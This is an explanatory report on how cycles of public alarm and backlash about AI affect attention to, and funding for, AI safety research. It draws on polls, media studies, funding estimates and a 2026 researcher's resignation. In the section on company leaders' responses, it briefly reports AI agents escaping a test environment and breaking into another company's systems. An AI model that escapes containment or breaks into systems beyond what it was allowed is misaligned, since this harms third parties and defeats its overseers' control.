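# How cycles of alarm and backlash shape attention and funding for AI safety research

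## What is a cycle of alarm and backlash?

A cycle of alarm and backlash starts when public warnings about a danger, and attention to them, rise quickly. People then react against the warning, those who give it or the policies they want. Attention later moves elsewhere, often while the danger remains. Artificial intelligence (AI) has set off several such cycles since about 2014. People have warned of outcomes as severe as human extinction, and critics have answered that the fear is exaggerated, self-serving or coordinated.

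Whether waves of alarm and backlash change what people do about the danger is a separate question from who is right about it. A working research field could grow out of an alarm that turns out to be mistaken, and a correct alarm won't necessarily start one.

AI safety research is technical and policy research meant to keep AI systems from causing severe harm. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which more than 100 contributors from 13 countries agreed to, divides it into four areas. The first is risk assessment, which includes testing how much a model would help someone attack a computer network or make a weapon. The second is building trustworthy systems, for instance by filtering dangerous material out of the data that models learn from. The third is control, which means monitoring a system once it is running and being able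 to intervene. The fourth is societal resilience, which the contributors added as a separate area in 2026 because growing misuse had convinced them that prevention alone would not be enough.

Some people who estimate AI safety funding define the field more narrowly. Stephen McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, last updated in January 2025, covers only work on risks from advanced AI, such as existential risks (human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects). It leaves out fairness, privacy and effects on jobs. Any total for "AI safety funding" depends heavily on how the field is defined.

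### Who pays for the research

Philanthropists are the easiest funders to track. The crowdfunding platform Manifund lists thirteen of them in its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Their figures add up to roughly $570 million given in 2025 and $1.85 billion expected for 2026, though many are best guesses and some money is counted twice because one funder gives to another. More than half of the 2026 total should come from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which spends mainly the fortune of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz also supplies $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round, and the technology investor Jaan Tallinn supplies the rest. So very few people decide where most of the philanthropic money goes.

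AI companies pay for their own safety teams, and outsiders have to guess at the cost. McAleese multiplied estimated team sizes by typical salaries, doubled the result to cover computing and overheads, and arrived at about $32 million a year for four companies together. That estimate is now old, and the companies have grown enormously since, but the share they spend on safety may not have risen. In an opinion column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) used a rough estimate of staffing at the leading companies and judged that investment in safety roles looked negligible beside the money spent on making systems more powerful.

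Governments are the third kind of funder. The British science ministry, DSIT (2025), planned £66 million for the AI Security Institute in the 2025/26 financial year and a flat £60 million in each of the next four years, enough to maintain current operations. Some projects draw on more than one kind of funder. A £5.6 million pledge from OpenAI helped bring the institute's research fund, the Alignment Project, above £27 million, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

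Public attention could influence these funders in different ways. Ministers answer to voters, and few people will defend a forgotten budget line when cuts come. Companies need to reassure customers and regulators. Attention should matter least to a donor like Moskovitz, who needs nobody's permission, although it might still bring in new donors or make the problem feel more or less urgent to existing ones. People who want the field to grow act as if persuasion works. Casper and Mindermann explain, for example, that Singapore convened the meeting behind the consensus document to drive private and public investment in safety research.

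### Downs's issue-attention cycle

The American economist Anthony Downs gave the best-known account of why attention fades. In his 1972 essay "Up and Down with Ecology", he started from the observation that American interest in the environment had surged much faster than the environment had changed. He concluded that attention to most domestic problems follows its own five-stage course. The blog post *Issue-attention cycle* (2018) reprints the essay at length.

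1. **The pre-problem stage.** A bad condition exists and some experts or interest groups already worry about it, but the public does not. Conditions are usually worse at this point than they will be when the public takes notice.
2. **Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm.** Dramatic events, such as the American urban riots of 1965 to 1967, wake the public up. People are frightened and at the same time confident that society can fix the problem soon, partly because they press politicians to say so.
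3. **Realising the cost of significant progress.** A solution turns out to need a great deal of money and real sacrifices. People also notice that the problem grows out of arrangements that benefit many of them. Cars cause smog and congestion, and they also give millions of people their mobility.
4. **Gradual decline of intense public interest.** Some people lose heart. Others find the subject threatening and push it out of mind, and others get bored. By then a newer issue is usually entering its own second stage.
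5. **The post-problem stage.** The issue drifts into a long limbo, with occasional revivals.

In the fourth stage, attention can fall even if the problem hasn't shrunk. It falls because people have learned what a solution would require and because other issues are in the news.

Downs thought only some problems go through this cycle. These problems tend to hurt a minority, usually under 15% of the population, so most people have no daily reminder of them. They arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority. They also have no exciting qualities, or have lost them, which matters because much of the public consumes news as entertainment, as Downs wrote in a line quoted by Simonpoli (2023). AI fits these criteria only partly. Many people and firms benefit from the technology, but extinction is not something a minority already suffers from, and the subject can still excite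 people.

For research funding, the most important part of the theory is Downs's claim that the agencies and programmes governments set up at the peak of attention "almost always persist" and often achieve something after the public has moved on. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, set up as part of President Johnson's War on Poverty and still running in 1972, though on far less money than its task required. A problem that has been through the cycle therefore gets more attention and effort than one the public has never discovered. If that holds for AI, a short period of alarm could affect research funding for decades.

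Downs offered this as an observation, without data. Peters and Hogwood (1985) looked for evidence in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*. They coded 2,071 changes in the structure of the US federal government between March 1933 and July 1982, counting each time officials or Congress founded, replaced or abolished an organisation. Nearly every policy area had a clear peak decade. In five areas that peaked in the middle of the period, activity was on average 66% higher after the peak than before it, which Peters and Hogwood took as support for Downs.

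That number overstates the support. Housing also peaked in the 1940s but is not among the five. By the paper's counts, it had 16 events in the 1930s and averaged about 16 a decade after its peak. Education is among the five, but its total activity was highest in the 1970s, the last decade in the data, so there is no later decade to compare. Peters and Hogwood also found that much of the later activity replaced bodies founded in the first rush, sometimes because the founders had made mistakes in their hurry. A government may therefore stay involved in a subject after the peak even if particular offices do not last.

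They also noticed a gap in the theory. Downs never made clear whether the public discovers the costs before or after the government acts. If the public discovers them before, the surge may leave no institution at all. By the time of a later discovery, the new agency already has staff and clients who will fight for it. This is one reason why political scientists care about policy windows, the short periods in which a law or programme can pass.

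A larger omission is that nobody in Downs's account opposes the people raising the alarm. He mentions the automobile and highway lobbies only as groups that benefit from the status quo, not as groups that run campaigns or attack scientists. In his account, interest declines because ordinary people tire of the subject.

The environmental scientist Donella Meadows included a backlash in her version of the cycle, but traced it to journalists' appetite for a new angle. In a newspaper column of April 1995, she described reporters who discover a danger, exaggerate it by goading extremists into dramatic statements, and then, once everyone is frightened, find a few doubters. The reporters pronounce the movement dead, drop the topic and later start again. She had watched environmental coverage go through this cycle twice.

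An organised opponent, such as a firm or political group with something to lose, doesn't have to wait for the public to get bored. It can time its campaign for the week before a vote, for example, and target a particular bill, funder or scientist. It can also continue after newspapers stop covering the issue. One of its standard charges is that the warning is a moral panic, a burst of hostile concern out of proportion to the threat. Downs's theory doesn't help predict when such a campaign will succeed.

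### Concern is not salience

"The public is worried about AI" can mean that concern is high or that salience is high. Concern is how likely or how bad people say a danger is when asked about it. Salience is how high the issue ranks among the things they think about or vote on. In a mid-2026 poll on AI, the two were far apart.

The American magazine *The Argument* surveyed 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Of these, 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues, and 25% thought extinction was likely but did not name AI as a top issue.

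If 27% of voters think AI will probably end humanity, and 25% think so but don't rank AI as a leading political issue, then only about 2% both expect extinction and rank AI. That is roughly one in thirteen of those who expect extinction, and about a third of the 6% who rank AI. Rounding makes these fractions approximate, but most voters who rank AI seem to have something other than extinction in mind. Jobs and data centres are obvious candidates. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) mentions a poll in which 72% of respondents opposed an AI data centre in their own community.

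"Don't care" in Jain's title is an overstatement, because a voter who can name only two priorities may care about five things. Competition for those two places was strong in 2026, when the economy, healthcare and the Iran war led voters' priorities, as Saad (2026) reported for the polling firm Gallup in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*. Jain argued that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives. He compared it with abortion, where earlier polls had not shown how sharply opinion would turn once the Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade. On that view, the 27% reflects an existing worry that a crisis could bring out, but it might equally reflect answers given with little thought, and there is no way to tell which from the survey.

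People can stay concerned about an issue for years after it loses salience, as they did with the environment, Downs's own example. Resources for the Future, an American research institute, reviewed a decade of polls and concluded that support for environmental protection had lasted, even though few people still named pollution when asked for the biggest problems. A fall in salience is therefore poor evidence that a backlash has changed anyone's mind.

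### Four outcomes and a common cause

Four outcomes need separate measurement, because a wave of alarm could move one and leave the others where they were.

| Outcome | What to count | Where the count misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | News articles, the wording of coverage, polls that ask for the most important issues | A war or a recession can push AI down the ranking though nobody worries less |
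| Money | Grant databases, government budgets, estimates of company spending | The same dollar can appear twice, and a five-year grant can land in one year |
| People | Staff numbers, applications to training programmes, researchers who describe their field as AI safety | Job titles are a poor guide to what people work on |
| Law | Statutes, executive orders and new agencies, with proposals kept apart from what passes | A new law may only write down what firms already do |

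Even money, which looks like the most reliable of the four, can have two totals for the same funder in the same year. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts its 2025 commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building at $351 million. Manifund's figure for that year is $409 million, which matches the sum of two entire funds in Coefficient's public grants database. That database also omits some very large grants, including $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. A trend line that switched from one source to the other would show a false jump.

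Even with good measurements, a joint rise in attention and money doesn't show that alarm brought in the money, because progress in AI could drive both. Let *P* stand for progress in AI, and let attention be *aP* + *u* and money be *bP* + *v*, where *u* and *v* collect all other influences and are unrelated to *P* and to each other. Attention has no effect on money in this model, but their covariance, which measures how far they move together, is *ab* times the variance of *P*. This is positive whenever progress raises both.

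AI probably follows this pattern. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) finds that news coverage of generative AI, mostly in American outlets, spikes around major breakthroughs and policy debates. The tone of coverage also shifts with product releases. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) compares articles from before and after the chatbot's release by the situations their words evoke. It finds a much larger share of language about warning afterwards, and more mentions of unspecified "AI risks".

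Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, committed $168 million to this work in 2024, doubled that in 2025 and expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. In a post explaining this growth, the head of the grantmaking cites rapid progress in capabilities, AI agents that write software, AI companies' revenue growth and personal experience of using the systems. The post also cites the need to prepare the field for a possible wave of new donors. Public alarm is not among the stated reasons, which is evidence against the idea that headlines lead directly to grants. The evidence is not decisive, because news coverage may still influence grantmakers and may have drawn the expected donors to the subject.

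Funding can also produce attention. Coefficient, for example, accepts applications for media projects as part of building the field. Peters and Hogwood's figures have a similar weakness, because the energy crisis of the 1970s gave Americans a reason to worry about energy and the federal government a reason to reorganise its energy agencies, whether or not officials were responding to the polls.

Timing can rule out some explanations, since a wave of headlines cannot have caused grants that a funder approved before it. Cases where alarm and technical progress diverge are more informative. An open letter or a scandal can raise attention in a month when no system has improved, and a hostile campaign can grow while systems are improving quickly. If funding rises and falls with the headlines in such periods, attention probably has some effect of its own, but if funding continues to track technical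 progress, the headlines mostly had little effect on it.

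## When has alarm about AI risen and fallen since 2014?

Alarm about AI rose modestly in 2014 and 2015, steeply in the spring of 2023 and again in 2025. No single measure covers all three waves. Most detailed studies of news coverage start in 2020 or later, and the most useful poll series starts in April 2023, when the biggest wave was already under way. Comparisons between the first and second waves are therefore rough.

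### A small wave, then quiet

In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which argued that a machine far more intelligent than people could escape their control, and that its makers would have to solve this problem before they built it. The physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk gave similar warnings that year. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter that many AI researchers signed. The letter was mild, and called for research on making AI systems robust and beneficial but not for a halt to building them.

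These warnings left little trace in newspapers' talk of the end of the world. An article in The Conversation follows the threats that newspapers have linked to the word "apocalypse" over several decades, and AI is practically absent through 2015. That is a narrow test, since a journalist can report Hawking's fears without using the word. Fast and Horvitz, whose study of 30 years of *New York Times* coverage is summarised in *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), did find growing concern about losing control of AI, together with growing hope for benefits such as better healthcare. Both findings can be true if the worry was spreading within a subject that newspapers still seldom covered. Even in 2016, only 0.31% of *Wall Street Journal* articles, about one in 320, contained both an AI term and a word such as "risk" or "threat", according to Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock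 Market?*

Over the next six years AI news was mostly about business. Researchers who mapped British coverage in 2018 found that nearly 60% of articles were tied to an industry product, initiative or announcement, and that a third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites these figures as evidence that AI journalism is too friendly to companies. There were occasional scares, such as when OpenAI decided in 2019 to release its language model GPT-2 in stages. In June 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine publicly claimed that one of the company's chatbots was sentient, but the press mostly didn't believe him.

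### Spring 2023

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and the first arguments about it concerned copyright and cheating at school. The mood changed in February 2023, when the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose published a disturbing conversation with Microsoft's new Bing chatbot. Microsoft's chief technology officer called it one of the most-read stories in the newspaper's history. The main events of the wave followed within four months:

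- **14 March.** OpenAI released GPT-4, a much more capable model than the one ChatGPT had started with.
- **22 March.** The Future of Life Institute issued a second open letter, which called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. If they refused, governments should impose a moratorium.
- **29 March.** Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote in *Time* that six months was not enough. He wanted all large training runs shut down, and governments willing to bomb a data centre that broke the ban.
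- **1 May.** The *New York Times* reported that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had left Google and could now speak freely about the dangers of AI.
- **30 May.** The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Several hundred researchers and developers signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes.

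*Time* put "The End of Humanity" on its cover of 12 June. Techdirt's *2023: The Year Of AI Panic* (2023), by the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, is a hostile but useful chronology of the episode. She points out that many people who signed the pause letter did not believe that AI threatened human survival and wanted to draw attention to other risks. The number of signatures is therefore a poor measure of how many experts feared extinction.

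On 8 June, a blogger at the University of Nottingham searched a news database for AI together with "existential risk" and found more than 2,000 articles. By The Conversation's count, 2023 was the first year in which more "apocalypse" articles mentioned AI than nuclear weapons.

The polls are harder to interpret. In April 2023 the polling firm YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would cause the end of the human race, and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. At least four other possible causes of extinction worried more people. The poll came after the pause letter but before Hinton's departure and the extinction statement. The next reading, in November, was 43% (YouGov, *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI*, 2023). If the two later events raised concern, it had fallen back by then. The series also can't show whether the events of March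 raised concern, because it has no reading from before them, and concern may already have been nearly as high.

### The cooling of 2024 and the recovery of 2025

By the end of 2024, the share of adults concerned about extinction had dropped to 36%, according to a YouGov survey of 1,110 adults reported by MarketingProfs. The table also includes a broader question, whether AI's effects on society will be negative. The later figures come from YouGov (2025) and YouGov (2026).

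| Date of survey | Concerned that AI will end the human race | Expect negative effects on society |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% | – |
| November 2023 | 43% | – |
| Late 2024 | 36% | 34% |
| March 2025 | 37% | 40% |
| April 2025 | – | 41% |
| June 2025 | 43% | 47% |
| March–April 2026 | – | 46% |

A fall of ten points is too big to be sampling error, although the April 2023 poll had only three questions and the later ones were longer surveys about AI, which may have affected the answers. The recovery is less certain. Each later survey has a margin of error of about four points, so the difference between two of them has a margin of about √(4² + 4²), or 5.7 points, which the six-point rise between March and June 2025 barely exceeds. The broader question rose by 13 points in about half a year, which is much firmer evidence that opinion had turned against AI again.

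It isn't clear why concern fell in 2024. People may have tired of the subject, as Downs would have predicted, or the backlash may have persuaded some of them. Growing familiarity with chatbots seems a less likely explanation, because 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about extinction, well above the average.

Alarm about AI did provoke a backlash. In Techdirt's *2024: AI Panic Flooded The Zone, Leading To A Backlash* (2024), Weiss-Blatt wrote that the panic had peaked and then fallen. Her evidence was political: the veto of a safety bill in California, second thoughts in Europe about its AI Act, and an incoming Trump administration that seemed less willing to listen to warnings of doom. She gave no count of news coverage. She was also not a neutral observer, having written a year earlier that the campaign to raise alarm might backfire and that she hoped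 for a reckoning.

Her account matches the polls for 2024 but not for 2025, when public concern rose again during the first months of the administration whose arrival she had described as a change of mood. Officials can evidently embrace a backlash while the public becomes more worried.

### A plateau in 2026

During this period, the people raising the alarm began to pay for mass persuasion, after a decade of mostly trying to persuade elite institutions. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes the campaign in the spring of 2026. Videos on the British non-profit ControlAI's own YouTube channel had drawn just over 8,000 views since the start of 2025. One paid collaboration drew 1.6 million, and an episode of the popular science show SciShow that ControlAI sponsored drew 1.8 million. The trailer for *The AI Doc*, a documentary about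 the danger, had 5.8 million views.

The backlash was also harsh. After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, people in the industry, including an OpenAI executive, blamed the rhetoric of "doomers". David Sacks, until recently the White House's adviser on AI, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's low opinion of the technology.

Polls showed little change in opinion through all this. The share of Americans who expected AI to harm society was 47% in June 2025 and 46% in the spring of 2026. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has better evidence, because 1,241 people were interviewed twice, in February–March and June–July. In the full samples, the share who had heard at least a moderate amount about AI fell from 78% to 76%, and the share who expected a negative impact on the United States fell from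 42% to just under 40%. Neither change is distinguishable from noise.

Opposition to new data centres in the respondent's own area did rise sharply, from 49% to 61% in four months, and the people interviewed twice shifted by about as much. But people can object to a data centre as a visible local nuisance without fearing extinction. According to the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketers who work on AI safety, the public ranks existential risk lowest among its worries about AI, behind job losses and the effect on human relationships. The group would presumably have preferred a different result, which makes the finding more credible.

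Differences in poll wording can make alarm appear to rise or fall when it hasn't. In October 2025 Yahoo and YouGov asked 1,770 adults about several predictions, and Android Central reported that most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day. In the same poll, 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. Seven months later, in the survey of voters that Jain described, only 27% called extinction by AI likely. The two polls asked different questions of different groups, so the gap between them can't be read as a collapse in fear. None of these polls covers the wave of September 2026.

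### How much AI news is about danger?

Claims of media panic and media hype about AI, which different critics often make about the same newspapers, get little support from the largest study of the question. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, collected English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024, and had a language model list the harms each one reported. Of 42,853 articles about AI, 16,312 reported at least one harm. Of those, 50.6% dealt with harms to society, such as lost jobs and political deception, and 32.9% with legal matters and rights, including privacy and discrimination. Existential risk appeared in 7.24%.

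That comes to about 1,180 articles, or slightly under 3% of the AI articles in the sample. Even in a period that included the spring of 2023, extinction was a small part of AI news. The exact share is uncertain because the model's labels often disagreed with those of human coders, and the study kept only the kinds of harm for which the model found at least 70% of the cases the coders had marked. Paywalls also kept many articles out of the sample.

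The share was highest in Europe and the Middle East, at about 9%, and lowest in Africa. Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk in 9.1% of their articles on AI harms, and left-leaning outlets in 6.8%. The data end before the Trump administration took office, so they may not reflect the backlash that some readers associate with the American right.

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), by the same three researchers, looks more closely at American politics. It covers 12,385 articles from six countries, 7,893 of them American. Its method and period are nearly the same as those of their other study, so it is not independent confirmation. It shows that outlets can give a subject similar space but mean different things by it. When covering the safety and failures of AI systems, left-leaning outlets wrote about unreliable chatbots with weak guardrails, while right-leaning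 ones wrote about loss of control and the end of humankind. On misuse, right-leaning outlets worried that the government would make AI "woke", while left-leaning ones worried that AI would spread far-right propaganda. Only 5.8% of the American articles, roughly 460, came from the outlets rated furthest to the right, so a few prolific websites could account for much of the pattern.

Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, compared 8,924 articles about AI with 4,000 on other subjects, from 12 news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. They used language models to extract the moral of each story. The moral was caution far more often in North American articles on AI than in those from elsewhere. About 33% of the North American articles on AI were negative in tone, compared with 13% to 15% in the other regions. But North American articles on other subjects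 were negative even more often, at 41%.

Piper and Pearman also found that the regional gap in cautionary morals shrank from 15.1 percentage points to 5.0 once they adjusted for tone. This result is weaker than the first. An article may be negative because it describes a danger from AI, and adjusting for tone would then remove part of the concern the adjustment is meant to isolate.

Research on individual newspapers suggests that coverage of AI grew more critical but not apocalyptic. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* reports that a study of leading American, Dutch and Brazilian papers from June 2020 to September 2023 found more critical reporting than earlier work had assumed. The Reuters Institute's finding that coverage was industry-led rests partly on the British data from 2018, so the two findings may describe different years.

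### Did attention settle at a higher level?

The longest series on AI fits Downs's expectation that a problem keeps more attention after its peak than it had before the public discovered it. The share of *Wall Street Journal* articles containing both an AI term and a risk term rose from 0.31% in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025, a 25-fold increase, with an especially sharp rise after 2022, according to Shen. Two years after the extinction statement, coverage was still far above its 2016 level, though these two figures don't rule out a temporary dip in 2024.

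The series measures alarm only loosely. An article counts if it has one word from each list anywhere in the text. A report on Harvard's endowment qualified because it mentioned AI and, separately, threats to university funding. Shen sorted the articles into 18 topics and checked the 20 most typical of each. By the paper's counts, 165 of those 360 articles (46%) actually discussed a harm from AI. The 360 articles were not a random sample, but false matches are clearly common, and their number probably grew as AI became a routine subject in business news.

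Let *A* be the share of all articles that mention AI, and *q* the share of those that discuss a danger from it. The share of all articles that discuss AI danger is then *Aq*. If *A* rises 25-fold and *q* stays the same, *Aq* also rises 25-fold, even if journalists are no more worried than before. There is some evidence that *q* has fallen. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which tracks news reports of harm from AI, notes that incidents seem to be getting more attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news.

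The dangers under discussion also change. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts media reports into 14 themes and finds that some have gained a larger share of coverage, some come and go, and others have declined. Total coverage could therefore stay stable even if a particular worry disappeared from the news.

The public probably reads much more about AI's dangers in general now than it did before 2023, but it is unknown whether it also reads more about extinction. Answering that would take a yearly count of articles on existential risk from about 2014 to the present. Allaham and colleagues' data cover only 2022 to 2024, and The Conversation's comparison with nuclear weapons ends with 2023, the peak year. The polls suggest that concern about extinction fell and then mostly recovered, but they lack a baseline that would show whether it ever returned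 to its starting level.

The recovery doesn't fit Downs's theory well. Downs assumed that the problem stays much the same, but AI has kept changing, and a steady supply of new models could keep attention high even if people tired of each warning as quickly as he expected. Separating the effect of new models from that of fatigue would require a year or two in which AI stopped improving, and there has been no such pause since 2023.

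## How does one warning become a national alarm?

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and explained why in seven short posts. Within about a week, the heads of the leading AI companies, several senators and the American president had spoken publicly about the dangers of AI. Earlier resignations with much the same message had drawn far less attention. The social amplification of risk framework, which describes how warnings gain or lose force as people pass them on, helps trace the episode step by step but is less useful for explaining why this warning spread when others did not.

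### The social amplification of risk

The geographer Roger Kasperson and seven colleagues published the framework in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 1988. They wanted to explain why some hazards that experts consider minor cause an uproar, while others that kill many people every year attract little notice.

The process begins with a risk event, which may be an accident or only a new report about a known danger. Few people witness the event, so everyone else depends on signals, meaning the images, numbers and phrases they receive about it. These signals pass through "stations", such as scientists, government agencies, journalists, campaign groups and friends. People at each station pick out part of what they receive, interpret it in light of their existing beliefs, and pass on something slightly different. They amplify the signal if they make the danger seem bigger, and attenuate it if they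 make the danger seem smaller.

Kasperson and his colleagues thought that four features of the information mattered most: how much of it there is, how far experts dispute it, how dramatic it is, and what associations its wording carries. A large volume of information can alarm people even when much of it is reassuring. The public response also depends on what the psychologist Paul Slovic, a co-author, called signal value. An accident with few casualties can still frighten people badly if it suggests that nobody really understands or controls the technology.

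These responses have secondary effects. Voters demand regulation, customers stay away, and a place or product can acquire a stigma that outlasts the danger. The effects can spread to other firms and industries, and each effect can start the process again. The standard example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. It killed nobody outright, but it led to stricter, more expensive rules for reactors across the country and hardened opposition to nuclear power.

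### Amplified compared with what?

The anthropologist Steve Rayner objected to the amplifier metaphor as soon as the framework appeared. An electronic amplifier works on an original signal, so the word suggests that there is a true level of risk, which experts know and the public distorts. Kasperson and his colleagues replied that they had not meant this. Experts' estimates also contain value judgements, and the framework covers neglected dangers as well as exaggerated ones.

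That reply works better for reactors than for human extinction. To show that a public response is exaggerated, one has to show that it is large relative to the expected harm. For car crashes, accident statistics provide an estimate of that harm. For extinction by AI, the expected harm is what Coxon and his critics disagree about, so anyone who says that society amplified the risk beyond its real size has assumed the answer. A more modest use of the framework compares the message that reaches a station with the message that leaves it, which doesn't require an estimate of the harm.

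Critics have also complained that the framework can fit any result, because its users can say that the stations amplified a warning that spread and attenuated one that didn't. Defenders reply that the framework is meant to organise research, not to make predictions by itself, but that specific claims within it can be proved wrong. Ortwin Renn and colleagues tested some of these claims in 1992 on 128 hazard events and found that public reactions depended more on how many people had been exposed to a hazard than on how many it had hurt.

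In a 2015 experiment, Mehdi Moussaïd, Henry Brighton and Wolfgang Gaissmaier gave people information about the benefits and harms of a controversial antibacterial chemical and had them pass it along chains of ten. The messages became shorter and less accurate. People reshaped each message to fit what they already thought, so their judgements of the risk were better preserved than the facts.

The 1988 paper assumed a world of newspapers and television. On social media, any reader can amplify a warning, and software helps decide who sees it. When Fellenor and colleagues analysed 25,600 tweets about ash dieback, a tree disease that reached Britain in 2012, they found that users took fragments of the news and connected them to their own interests. Traditional media still mattered, since many of the tweets linked to them. Platforms also display how many people have viewed a post, and later readers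 take a high count as a sign that the post is important.

### Coxon's thread

Coxon was 27 and worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He had spent about three years in the industry, mostly at OpenAI. In the thread, he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that senior staff express this fear more openly in private than to the press. He was optimistic that American companies could agree to slow down, but thought preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving AI systems.

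The first post had 86 million views by the next morning, according to Harding's *Anthropic Researcher Claims AI Could ‘Kill Us All,’ Publicly Quits*. Forlini (2026) put the count above 150 million on the afternoon of 10 September, and Johnston's *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026) reported 173 million by 25 September. One person can view a post several times, so view counts can exceed the number of people reached. The Associated Press nevertheless reported that the posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight, in a story MPR News ran as *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

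Other details changed as more outlets covered the story. The left-wing British site Novara Media ran the headline *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’* (Williamson, 2026), but Coxon had written "by the end of the decade", which was a little over four years away. His optimism about agreements between companies did not suit a headline. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, pointed out that Coxon had called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they were under, not fake.

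The launch was planned to some extent. Sceptics noticed that the *Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive quoting Coxon 18 minutes before the thread appeared, and that three AI policy accounts shared the thread within 15 minutes. The blogger paddo (2026) called this an ordinary press embargo in *I Agree With Jacob*. Either way, journalists had the story before the public did, so the episode was never purely a social-media phenomenon.

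Then Coxon's colleagues backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), replied 83 minutes after the thread began, based on the posting times encoded in X's post numbers. He wrote that Coxon was correct and that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Another Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the moment called for extreme caution.

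Researchers and the public seem to have understood Hubinger's number differently. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), a 10% chance of doom can be shorthand inside an AI company for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Outsiders heard something closer to an aircraft maker's head of safety giving the next plane a one-in-ten chance of disaster. The public heard the same number as researchers, but without the habits of speech that made it sound normal to them. The number is a personal estimate that isn't based on accident statistics.

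Coxon went on a media tour the day he posted, and the story appealed to the conservative Daily Wire as much as to Novara. The singer Sheryl Crow urged her Instagram followers to take him seriously (Garfinkle, 2026, *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream*), and CNN's Anderson Cooper interviewed him. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of AI companies, objected in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030* (2026) that the media rarely separated what Coxon could know from what he was guessing. Marcus thought Coxon was a good witness to what people at the two companies believe, but that some of his other claims were outside his expertise.

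### The company leaders respond

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". He wrote that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. That summer, OpenAI's AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei argued that every leading developer should behave as if it had suffered that incident itself. The next day he told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

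*Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, who runs a rival AI company, responded "Dario is right", and that OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed too. Altman also told *Fortune* that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, and gave AI safety as the reason. This business decision followed the alarm and is a secondary effect in the framework's terms, although OpenAI may also have had other reasons to postpone a share sale.

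The leaders agreed with Coxon about the danger but much less about the remedy. In his essay, Amodei ruled out halting model training. Altman explained that "pacing" meant progressing more slowly than possible, not stopping. In paddo's view, agreeing with Coxon required no sacrifice from Amodei and changed nothing.

That may be right about Anthropic's plans, but the statements still changed the debate outside the company. After 12 September, critics could no longer dismiss the alarm as one junior employee's opinion, and accusations of self-interest became more appealing instead. Within days, a campaign against the safety movement had begun and President Trump was calling fears of an AI takeover a hoax.

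### What the polls recorded

Johnston reported that polling by Blue Rose Research, Democratic pollster David Shor's firm, suggested that AI's salience had risen more in a week than in the past year. The source is Shor's X post of 16 September, eight days after the thread. Johnston, who sympathises with the safety groups, does not give the question's wording or the size of the rise.

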